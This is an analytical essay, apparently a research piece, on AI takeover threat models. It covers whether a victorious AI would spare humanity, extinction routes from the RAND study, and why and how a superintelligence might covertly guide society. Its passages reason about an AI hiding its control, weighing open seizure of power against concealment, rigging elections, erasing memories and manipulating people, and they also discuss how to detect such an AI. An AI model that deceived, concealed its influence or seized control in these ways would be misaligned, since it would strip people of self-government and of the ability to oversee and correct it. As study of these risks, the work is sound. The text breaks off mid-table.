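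People often reply that the AI could mine asteroids instead of the Earth. Soares answers that an indifferent AI would harvest both, as long as the Earth yielded more energy than the harvest used. The AI might also kill people indirectly, since the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors.

People might also threaten the AI, because having built one superintelligence, they could build a rival to it. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever while they tried to outwit the surveillance. A commenter under his post doubts this, because running several superintelligent guards for each person would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive. Anyone who tried to build a rival would also start far behind, because the AI would control every chip factory.

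Being useful wouldn't protect people for long either. Horse numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and Soares thinks the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around. An AI that could turn human bodies into better workers or trading partners would gain by doing so.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thinks the by-products of industry are a more plausible danger than a darkened Sun. An AI that expanded its factories as fast as it could might ruin the human habitat without intending to hurt anyone. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, gives boiling oceans as an example. He agrees with Soares that if an all-powerful AI had no reason to keep people alive, they would all die. The dispute is about how strong a reason the AI would need and how likely it is to have one.

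### The price of sparing everyone

Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humanity. He thinks keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt also expects a delay of less than a month, and very probably less than a year. He expects the AI to lose well under a billionth of everything it could eventually reach. For a project lasting a billion years, a one-year delay would lose one part in a billion.

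A very weak motive might be enough for an AI to keep people alive if that took only a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people would willingly spend far more than that on many things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies that an AI wouldn't spare Earth merely because it easily could. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. He argues that asking an AI to let that light through is like asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, and that Arnault would refuse.

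Yudkowsky's comparison holds for an AI that is indifferent to people, but not for one with anything like the ordinary human reluctance to kill. Plenty of rich people would throw away a letter begging for $77, but very few would kill the writer to gain $77. Someone wholly indifferent to the writer would see no difference between the two.

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that an AI would care about people even slightly. Soares argues that getting an AI to care a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky compares it to writing a computer system that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require somebody to write all of Windows 11.

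Christiano thinks AIs probably acquire their preferences messily, and that there are many ways to end up caring a little about the civilisation that built you. He could see putting the chance that an AI would care this much as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%. The Windows comparison also assumes that concern for people has no effect until it is complete. A dog has no theory of human welfare, but its attachment to its owner still stops it from biting him. It is less clear whether such a crude attachment would still restrain something far more powerful than a dog.

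An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them in exchange for something from others. Greenblatt suggests that the AI might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humanity alive. He also considers "acausal trade", in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each predicts that the other will do the same.

In the comments on his notes, Greenblatt estimated about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He estimated about a 75% chance that trade would give them a reason to do so, if they care about acausal trade and nobody offers them more to do something else. His optimism is therefore based more on trade than on kindness, and the trade depends on beings that nobody has any evidence for.

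### When slight concern fails

Another commenter objected that people who care slightly about something might not spend even a small share of their money on it. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you buy only peaches, rather than spending 1% of your fruit budget on apples. Similarly, if sparing the Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion, an AI that valued a living humanity at half a galaxy would take the galaxy, even though it cares about people.

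Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means a willingness to use a tiny share of one's resources to help people, however much else that share could achieve. He thinks this is a fairly natural way to care, because even people with quite utilitarian views wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critics agree that it is natural for humans but see no reason to expect it in an AI. Neither side has evidence about which kind of concern training would produce, though that could determine whether an AI would spare humanity if doing so meant giving up a galaxy.

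Even the kind of concern Greenblatt has in mind might not be enough. An impatient AI might consider a month's delay a heavy loss, although it would also have less reason to take over in the first place. Or the AI might never get round to helping, since people and organisations are notoriously bad at looking after tiny, easily met priorities unrelated to the rest of their work.

Competition seems the most serious of these problems. If several AIs are racing to expand, any that stops to build shelters for people may lose a large part of its share to the others, even though the delay barely reduces what the AIs gain as a group. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, which would leave little time for such a conflict.

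### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt turned these considerations into numbers. Every figure is a guess, and he said so, but the steps show which guesses matter most.

He starts with deaths from industrial growth:

1. There is about an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive.
2. There is about a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
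3. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is much stronger, which would overcome most of the obstacles. This lowers the 20% in the previous step to about 15%, and the result rises to about 72%.
4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, so he raises the figure a little more.

That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He then adds two other causes of death.

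| Cause of death | Chance that very many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people, or to do something equally bad to them | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No single figure; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. He guesses that an average of about 35% of people die in the remaining cases, which adds about 26 percentage points, so he estimates that about half of all people would die.

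He became more pessimistic in a later comment, where he put the chance that industrial growth kills most people at about 35% and the chance that it causes something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If his other guesses stayed the same, the total chance of extinction would rise to about a third.

The result depends mostly on the first step, which puts the chance that the AI has slight concern for people at 85%. One commenter accepted most of the reasoning but couldn't put that chance above 10–15%. At 15%, a motive strong enough to protect people would exist in only about 13% of takeovers, and Greenblatt's method would give a conclusion close to MIRI's.

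His definition of extinction also includes cases where a takeover causes all humans to die within 300 years. If an AI secretly guided people for two centuries and then killed them all, that would count as extinction, even though seven or eight generations would have lived under its guidance.

### What the AI would keep

An AI could care about something related to people without caring whether they stay as they are. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that most slightly human-like preferences wouldn't give humanity even a slightly nice future. An AI that behaves nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it could behave that way for many different reasons.

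Soares makes a similar point about conservation. People who set out to preserve nature might remove its suffering or change it to suit their taste, leaving a copy they preferred to the original. An AI that liked something about people might build a copy of humanity that it preferred, and Soares doesn't count this as sparing us. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined crude simulated humans who say "amazing work!!!" all day.

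Greenblatt thinks an AI might instead respect what existing people actually want, much as humans might leave some aliens alone on a planet that humans could use. A critic answered that this is a very narrow target, and that if we had good reason to expect such an AI, most of the alignment problem would already be solved. Greenblatt pointed out that people nonetheless have some respect of this kind. That shows such respect can arise, but people evolved among others they had to get along with, and an AI would come about differently.

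Survival could also take very different forms. An AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. It might scan their brains and keep them as uploads (digital copies that run on a computer), which could use as little as a trillionth of its resources. It could also store the copies without running them, in case someone later wanted to buy them.

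None of this would be covert guidance. People in a shelter beside a boiled ocean would know they were no longer in charge, and a stored copy of a person makes no choices for an AI to guide. An AI would have to leave people's cities, farms and governments more or less as they are to guide them in secret. So even if Greenblatt is right that some people would survive most takeovers, the chance that they would live in anything like a normal society is lower.

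### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, the research organisation RAND studied whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample involving nuclear war, disease or climate change.

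Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. The explosions would throw up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

Disease was harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the Earth. But the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of germs that killed nearly everyone infected. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had cut themselves off. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team couldn't rule out extinction by this route or determine whether it was likely.

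Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. They call this a true extinction threat but add that it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

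To succeed by any of these routes, an AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant machinery, be able to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to carry on without human support. At present it would lack the last of these. If a plague killed the people who keep the power on, the AI's computers would almost certainly stop before it could hunt down the survivors.

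In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the population. Once an AI had control, it could cause human extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

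This is a fair criticism if the AI is already in control. Most of the obstacles RAND describes are things people could do to save themselves, such as isolating their communities or spotting an illegal gas factory, and an AI with effectively all power could prevent them. Vermeer also writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. But the team didn't study unlimited industrial growth, which is how Soares and Greenblatt expect an AI to kill people without meaning to.

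The study is more informative about an AI that is still gaining power. Such an AI would have to keep enough people alive and working to run its machines, and if it meant to kill them later, it would have to hide from them. This covert preparation would end when the AI released the germs or the gas.

### Whether a victorious AI would go on hiding

An AI that nobody can stop no longer needs secrecy for protection, so it would need some other reason to hide.

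Secrecy would also delay the AI's growth. Greenblatt estimates that leaving the Earth intact and doing more of its growing in space would delay an AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. But astronomers would notice if it began to take Mercury apart. If it put off all visible growth for a century to stay hidden, it would lose one part in ten million of a billion-year project, a hundred times what it would lose by delaying one year to keep people alive. That is still a tiny loss, but an AI with no use for secrecy wouldn't accept it, even if it cared enough about people to spare them.

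Such an AI might have no reason to guide people either. If it doesn't need their labour and they can't threaten it, it makes little difference to the AI whom they elect or what they build. It might still want to stop them from building a rival superintelligence, as Tegmark's gatekeeper does. But an AI that could assign several guards to every person could simply announce a ban and enforce it.

If a victorious AI wanted to stay hidden, it would have no rivals and nobody could replace it, so its exposure risk would mainly be the chance that people discover it. If that chance were 1% a year, the AI would have about a 37% chance of staying hidden for a century (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

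| Chance of discovery each year | Still hidden after 30 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |

To have an even chance of staying hidden for a century, the AI would have to keep the risk of exposure below about 0.7% a year. An AI that controls the newspapers, universities and courts might manage this by suppressing most of what people discover about it. But it would have to deceive billions of people, including some who spend their lives looking for inconsistencies.

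Discovery needn't be a disaster for an AI that has all the power, because it could admit what it had done and rule openly from then on. The risk of discovery would therefore limit how long the secret lasted, but it would give the AI little reason to reveal itself early.

### Power that depends on the secret

An AI might control the advice, money and communications of every government but have no weapons or robots of its own. Ministers would obey it because they didn't know they were obeying. If they found out, they could cut off its electricity, so it would have to stay hidden to keep its effectively total power over human affairs.

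Keeping its control secret is the most natural way for an AI's covert guidance to outlast a takeover, but the risk of discovery gives the AI a strong reason to find a safer kind of power. At a 1% yearly risk, the secret would last about a hundred years on average. Suppose the AI wants control for a thousand years and would lose everything if people discovered it. An open seizure of power with only a 20% chance of success would give it 200 years of control on average, so it should choose that gamble over permanent hiding. (Waiting for better odds might be better still.) A constant risk of discovery therefore makes permanent hiding unattractive to an AI with long-term aims, unless seizing power openly is nearly hopeless or the AI can make the risk of discovery very low.

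An AI without total dominance could also kill people to keep power. Greenblatt notes that exterminating most of humanity might improve its chances. But killing fewer people might help it keep human allies for a time.

In the comments, Greenblatt argued that coups are often surprisingly bloodless because their leaders do better when they avoid bloodshed. Critics replied that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, whereas an AI might not. Greenblatt also mentioned *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which AIs build power gradually, since killing large numbers of people early would only have provoked a stronger response. The same reasoning would apply to an AI that secretly controlled every government but couldn't yet survive a war.

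### The need for human labour

An AI that still needs human workers has a reason to keep them alive. But it has a reason to hide from them only if they would work less willingly once they knew they were working for an AI. Dictators and colonial governments have made people work without hiding their own existence, and an AI could offer better wages than they did.

Suppose an AI that ruled openly would lose 5% of its output each year to strikes and sabotage, while one that stayed hidden would lose 2% because it couldn't build whatever it liked. The AI would then produce more by hiding. But if robots took over nine tenths of the work, the loss from strikes and sabotage might fall to 0.5%, and hiding would no longer be worthwhile.

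So this condition lasts only as long as people are hard to replace. A superintelligence in control of the world's industry would presumably work on replacing them. That is very unlikely to take centuries, but it could take decades, particularly if the AI had to build its robots in secret or leave the work to human companies. If it planned to reveal itself when the robots were ready, this period would be one of covert preparation.

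### A goal that includes belief in self-rule

An AI might value, as an end in itself, people's belief that they govern themselves. It would then stay hidden however powerful it became, even if it had armies of robots and no need for human workers, because revealing itself would destroy that belief.

An AI might want people to feel in charge because it cares about their welfare, but it could also acquire this goal through training. For example, if developers rewarded it whenever users reported feeling in charge, it might come to value that feeling and nothing else about the users. Such an AI would carefully preserve elections, but it might also rig the results whenever an honest vote threatened to make people feel powerless.

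The goal would have to be quite specific, because the doubts about slight concern apply here too. An AI that wanted only the belief in self-government could rewire people's brains to produce it, or fill a computer with simulated citizens who held it. The AI would covertly guide human society only if it wanted actual people to hold the belief while living more or less as they do now. It would also have to want something that their free choices wouldn't give it. Otherwise it could let them govern themselves, and the belief would be true.

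Trade with aliens could give the AI a similar motive. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggested that some aliens might pay extra for a fully preserved humanity, while others might prefer an untouched copy in storage. If a buyer wanted people who still believed they were running their own affairs, the AI would have a reason to hide from them for as long as it expected payment. This possibility deserves very little weight because it depends on a specific preference among aliens that may not exist.

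A goal that grew out of training is easier to imagine. Developers want users to be satisfied and to feel in control. An AI that learned to value those feelings more than whether they were justified would have a lasting reason to keep its influence secret, even if no developer meant it to deceive people about who governs them.

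## Hidden guidance for humanity's own good

An AI that cared about people might hide its influence because they would be worse off if they knew about it. Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is an early version of this idea and still one of the clearest.

### Asimov's Machines

In 2052, four supercomputers called the Machines, one for each region, run the world's economy. War and shortages have ended, but small things have started to go wrong. World Steel is overproducing, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a Spanish mercury mine is producing too little. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, finds that several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are disobeying the Machines in order to discredit them, and plans to outlaw the Society.

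Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that nobody can really disobey the Machines, because they treat any disobedience as data for the next problem. If a director always makes 10% more steel than a Machine recommends, the Machine can get about 100 tons by recommending 91. So if the Society's members are doing badly, the Machines must intend it.

Asimov's robots may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Since the Machines work for everyone, Calvin replaces "a human being" with "humanity". Her reasoning then goes like this:

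1. The Machines may not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow it to come to harm.
2. Economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else.
3. The likeliest cause of such disruption is the destruction of the Machines.
4. The Machines must therefore protect themselves, for humanity's sake.
5. The Society's members threaten them, so the Machines must remove these people from power while hurting them as little as possible.
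6. People would be unhappy to learn that they no longer control their future, so the Machines must not tell them.

The Machines are gentle about it. One member loses the iodine plant he runs to a more efficient competitor that the Machine failed to warn him about, and then takes a lesser job at the new plant. When Byerley's staff ask a Machine to explain the steel error, it answers that "the matter admits of no explanation", which Calvin takes as a refusal to give the explanation.

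The third step is weaker than it looks. Losing the Machines would be a disaster mainly because people have come to rely on them, and the head of one region tells Byerley that his people could manage without their Machine, though less well and more slowly. Any ruler who had made himself hard to replace could use the same argument to suppress his opponents.

Calvin gives another reason for secrecy, which is that people would fight the change. If they would be happier in a farming society, she suggests, the Machines would take them there without telling them. That reason would disappear once nobody could fight the Machines, but the wish to spare people's feelings would remain.

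As Deseret News recounts in a 2026 retelling, Calvin calls the Machines' control wonderful, Byerley calls it horrible, and Asimov leaves readers to decide.

### Guardians that hide and guardians that don't

Tegmark's benevolent dictator satisfies people's needs for food, safety and pleasure almost perfectly. His protector god also wants them to feel that their lives have meaning and purpose, so it has to hide and act through events that look like luck. For example, it would prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would put down to chance.

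Tegmark's protector god allows some suffering that it could prevent, because a guardian that prevented every disaster would reveal itself. He compares this to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who knew in advance about German submarine attacks but acted on only some of the warnings, so that the Germans wouldn't guess that Britain had broken their code. For the same reason, the AI keeps its best medicines and machines to itself and only hints at ideas that people are able to understand and develop for themselves.

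Tegmark notes that, apart from the hiding, the protector god resembles an earlier proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Goertzel suggested building an AI about as far above humans as humans are above apes, and connecting it to worldwide surveillance and a huge number of robots. It would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, help abolish disease and scarcity, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In the meantime, people would work out what kind of superintelligence they wanted. In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a version that would prevent superintelligence for ever.

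People would know about the Nanny, since Goertzel wants it to listen to their suggestions that it has misunderstood its goals. But he allows that one powerful party might install it without everyone else's permission. He also gives it a strong inhibition against actions that most people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. The Nanny could still act secretly when most people wouldn't object, and a majority might approve of each small secret intervention yet object to living under thousands of them.

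*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes an AI that would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that in one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

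Yudkowsky's ways of helping Fred include telling him about his mistake and quietly moving the diamond into box A. If the diamond were moved, Fred would get it and still believe he had chosen well, much as people would under a protector god.

Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't require secrecy, and he expected people to want openness. He imagined an AI that set a few background rules for the world, and thought people should be able to learn and understand all of them. But this was his guess about what humanity would choose, and he left it out of the AI's initial design. The AI could therefore become a hidden guardian if people's better-informed wishes favoured one.

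### Four premises

We can put the case for benevolent secrecy as an argument with four premises:

1. The AI knows what is good for people.
2. A sense that they rule themselves is part of that good.
3. Open rule by an AI would destroy that sense.
4. Hidden rule would not.

An AI that wants what is good for people, and thinks they need guiding, should therefore guide them in secret.

A superintelligence could probably satisfy part of the first premise easily, because it would know better than any minister which drug works or which bridge will fall down. It is much harder to know what people should want once they have the facts. Calvin suggests that a farming society, a completely urban one or a rigid caste system might be best for humanity, and that only the Machines know which. Medical or economic data alone couldn't settle which is best, because people would still have to decide how much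 they value learning, equality or quiet.

Yudkowsky distinguishes cases by how hard it would be to explain to people what they would want. Fred would agree about the diamond at once. Other conclusions might take him years of education to accept, and some might be incomprehensible to him. Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should stop at what Fred would readily accept, because people judge each other's deeper wishes badly and are too eager to meddle for another person's own good. He says different precautions apply to an AI. However, an AI that hides can't check its conclusions by explaining them to the people they affect.

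A hidden AI could learn a lot by watching people and asking them hypothetical questions, but if it misunderstood what they valued, nobody would know to correct it. People can complain to Goertzel's Nanny, which is a partial safeguard, but even that might not make it safe. According to the Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most of the problems in building any safe superintelligence.

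The second premise is true of many people. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and tried to act on his behalf. But "a sense that they rule themselves" could mean either a feeling or an accurate belief, and the argument depends on which one is meant.

Hidden rule can preserve people's feeling that they govern themselves, but it takes away actual self-government just as open rule does, and also keeps people from noticing the loss. The fourth premise is true only if the AI cares about the feeling and not about whether it is justified.

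Robert Nozick gave a reason to doubt that feelings are all that matter. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank. You would believe it was all real. Nozick thought most of us wouldn't plug in, because we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. Similarly, someone who wants to help govern their country presumably wants more than the experience of voting.

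The comparison isn't exact, because people under a protector god would have real children, write real novels and make most of their own decisions. Somebody who learned that they had spent forty years in Nozick's machine might also choose to stay, because everyone they loved was in it. So a person could reject hidden guidance in advance and still prefer not to hear about it once it was under way. This gives a kind AI that is already guiding people secretly some reason not to reveal itself, but it isn't much of a reason to start.

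Calvin also replies that humanity never had a say in its future, because it was always at the mercy of the weather, the economy and war. This is partly right, but a drought has no purpose that anyone could argue with. An AI that moved a country from cities to farms would have made a choice, and people could have given it reasons to choose differently.

The third premise gets some support from Tegmark's benevolent dictatorship scenario, where many people find their lives pleasant but meaningless. Scientists there have no real reason to investigate anything, since the AI already knows the answers. Even if the AI openly declined to share them, the scientists would know they were working on problems that had already been solved. Hiding does seem to let the AI spare them that knowledge.

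The premise is much less convincing for politics. Voters already leave some decisions to judges and central bankers without concluding that they no longer govern themselves. If people had voted for an AI guardian, knew its powers and could dismiss it, they might feel the same way. Even Goertzel's Nanny, which nobody could dismiss, would leave after 200 years. The premise is most plausible for an AI that nobody chose and nobody can remove, and people would have the most reason to want to know about that kind.

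Hidden rule could also do more damage than open rule if people discovered it, and an AI that cared about people would have to count their distress as a loss. Suppose life is worth 100 points a year to people under a hidden guardian, 90 under an open one, and 60 once they discover the deception. Over a century, hiding is better for them only if the secret lasts at least 75 years on average, which requires an exposure risk below about 0.6% a year.

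A superintelligent AI that secretly guided humanity might erase the memories of anyone who found out, to preserve people's feeling that they rule themselves. Each erasure would alter the mind of someone who had correctly worked out that they didn't. An AI willing to do that regularly would value the feeling far more than most people do.

### The morality of secret rule

Philosophers debated well-meant secrecy long before anyone imagined an AI practising it. As a utilitarian, Henry Sidgwick thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he accepted that an act could be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly. Suppose an official saves a life by breaking a safety rule. If nobody finds out, the only effect is the life saved, but if the act becomes widely known, others may start breaking the rule with worse judgement.

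This view is known as esoteric morality. Sidgwick added that people should keep fairly quiet about the view itself, since it would do harm if everyone believed it. This makes an AI's assurances hard to rely on, because an AI that accepted Sidgwick's reasoning would have grounds to say it didn't.

Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residence of a colonial governor. He objected to a few people holding the true theory and managing everyone else, who couldn't be trusted with it. He also thought that a society's institutions shouldn't depend on its members misunderstanding how they work. A defender of the protector god could reply that, unlike many colonial governors, this AI would be neither ignorant nor self-interested. But its rule would still depend on people misunderstanding how their society works.

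In *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick's view that secrecy can sometimes change whether an act is right, because it can change the act's consequences. That seems correct for anyone who judges acts only by their results. But a secret government is harder to justify than a single secret act, because it has to judge correctly in thousands of cases with nobody outside it to point out its mistakes.

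In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle couldn't be made public without defeating its purpose. A protector god would fail this test, because its principle is to guide people without their knowledge so that they feel free. Kant also recognised that passing the test doesn't make an action right, because somebody with overwhelming power has no need to conceal anything. A tyrant AI could announce all its plans and still carry them out.

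John Rawls set a similar condition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted principles of justice that everyone could accept while knowing that everyone else accepted them too. Under a protector god, people might debate their constitution for years without knowing that an AI had more power than anyone in their government.

People could agree to some secrecy in advance. They might vote for an AI guardian whose existence and aims were public but whose individual interventions stayed secret, much as voters accept spies whose operations they never hear about. This wouldn't be covert guidance, since the arrangement would be public. They might also vote to have the AI erase all memory of the vote. That would be covert guidance with the consent of everybody who voted, but their grandchildren would live under it without having agreed to it.

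Some of what a protector god does wouldn't count as manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation in *Online Manipulation* (2019) as hidden influence on someone's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how they decide. An AI that secretly repaired a faulty missile-warning system could save millions of people without tampering with anybody's judgement. But it would be manipulating voters if it invented rumours to frighten them away from a candidate, even a dangerous one. On this view, the manipulation would be wrong even if the result was good, because the voters wouldn't have made up their own minds.

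A protector god that intervened only to correct faulty warning systems would be much easier to justify. It would also guide society much less, since it would have to leave people free to make terrible choices.

### Could an honest AI do it?

Developers might hope to rule out secret guidance by training an AI to be honest. Whether that would work depends on what the AI learns to avoid.

An AI could do a great deal in secret without making false statements. Asimov's Machine, for example, doesn't tell an outright lie about the steel. Secrecy is harder to keep when somebody asks directly whether an AI is steering the country. Refusing to answer would look suspicious unless the AI had always refused such questions, even when it had nothing to hide.

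A protector god's main task is to maintain a false belief about who is in charge, so an AI that avoided deliberately creating false beliefs couldn't be one. An AI that felt obliged to volunteer whatever people would want to know would have to disclose its role from the start, because most people would want to know about it. An AI with either standard could still give advice or rule openly.

But an AI might value both honesty and people's happiness. If it weighed one against the other, and came to believe that the truth would make eight billion people miserable, concern for their happiness could outweigh its honesty. This is more likely if its developers taught it that small, kind deceptions are acceptable, since it might regard secretly governing people as a larger deception of the same kind. To prevent this, the AI would have to stay honest even when it was sure that a lie would help.

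In Yudkowsky's design, the AI looks ahead for anything that people would come to regret, and "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". If people would be horrified to find out about a hidden guardian, an AI working this way should decline to become one, however well it could keep the secret. But it would have to count the horror people would feel if they knew, not just the horror it expected them to feel, because otherwise it could avoid objections by making sure nobody ever found out.

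### Could anyone find out?

People inside a secretly guided society might notice a suspicious pattern, as Byerley does when he finds that four managers in trouble all belong to the Society for Humanity. If one senior manager in a hundred were a member, the chance that four picked at random would all be members is one in a hundred million. The pattern is hardly a coincidence, but it doesn't show who is responsible. Byerley's theory that members are sabotaging the economy predicts it just as well as Calvin's theory that the Machines are sabotaging the members.

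Byerley could tell the theories apart by trying to outlaw the Society. Calvin predicts that any such attempt will run into trouble at every turn, whereas if the saboteurs are human, the ban should go through and the errors should stop. But if the ban succeeded and Calvin then said that the Machines must have wanted it to, her theory would fit either result, and Byerley would learn nothing from the test.

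Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that a hidden AI is protecting your society, and that without one, your society would have a 60% chance of avoiding nuclear war for the next fifty years. If those years pass without a nuclear war, how much you should revise the 1% estimate depends on how reliably you think the AI would prevent one.

| Chance of peace if there is a hidden AI | Belief in the AI after fifty years of peace | Belief in the AI after a war |
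|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 80% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 1% | 1% |

In the top row, peace supports the theory because a war would have refuted it. In the bottom row, the AI lets wars happen exactly as often as they would have without it, perhaps to avoid suspicion. Nothing can then count for or against the theory, so your confidence in it should stay the same.

Believers in a hidden protector often make their belief harder to disprove without noticing. *No God to Save Us* describes a former believer who had never expected God to grant every wish, because that was too easy to disprove, but who felt sure God would step in if a horror were awful enough. A believer who raises that threshold after every new horror protects the belief but gives up the evidence for it. Someone who believed in a hidden AI protector could do the same, since its need to stay hidden could excuse any disaster.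 If they reasoned this way, they couldn't cite a narrowly avoided war as evidence of its care.

By the same reasoning, fifty ordinary years don't refute the idea. An opinion about it has to rest on other grounds, such as whether anybody has built an AI capable of secretly guiding society and how its developers trained it. Until such an AI exists, there is almost no reason to believe the theory.

A hidden AI might be imperfect and leave traces in computer logs, electricity bills or the work of an earlier, clumsier version of itself. To detect it, people could keep paper records that it couldn't alter, or make some decisions by rolling dice and see whether events kept pushing the results back in one direction. These methods could catch an AI that makes mistakes, but not one that controls what people read, measure and remember, because it could also change the results.

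Even if people discovered a hidden AI, they couldn't easily tell whether it was kind. An AI that cared about them might have arranged the same peaceful century as one that was keeping them calm while it built its factories, and both would say they had done it for humanity's own good.

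## Whether a society can be steered by persuasion and dependence

A hidden AI, kind or not, could guide a society only if it could change what people decide. It could do this by persuading individuals, advising the few who hold power, shaping what many people read, or running systems that institutions depend on. An AI trying to get a country's electricity might urge voters to support power stations, brief the energy minister, promote news about blackouts and run the grid.

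*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a superintelligence with its own goals might disempower humanity, perhaps with engineered germs. It would first prepare covertly, planning carefully and gaining influence by manipulating opinion, bribing people and hacking. An AI that meant to stay hidden would need the same skills, and would have to keep using them for generations.

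### Persuading one person at a time

Bengio and colleagues compare superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult talking a child into something bad for the child. An AI might know more than the people it talks to, reason better, manipulate more skilfully and ignore ethical limits. It might also find methods nobody has thought of, as Go programs found strategies the best human players hadn't imagined.

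An AI can't practise steering people as fast as a Go program can practise by playing itself millions of times overnight, and each attempt could leave a witness. It might learn from ordinary conversations instead, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

Current AI systems already persuade people fairly well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults rate their agreement with a political statement, talk for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and then rate their agreement again. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points.

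Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average, and using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Training specifically for persuasion could do more, and it made one small open model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The most effective combination of methods produced an estimated shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

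Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate, but under the most persuasive combination nearly 30% were inaccurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make facts up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. A hidden AI might therefore gain little from lying, and somebody could catch its lies.

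Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, a participant discussed one of ten policies with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The debaters who took part had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000.

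| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
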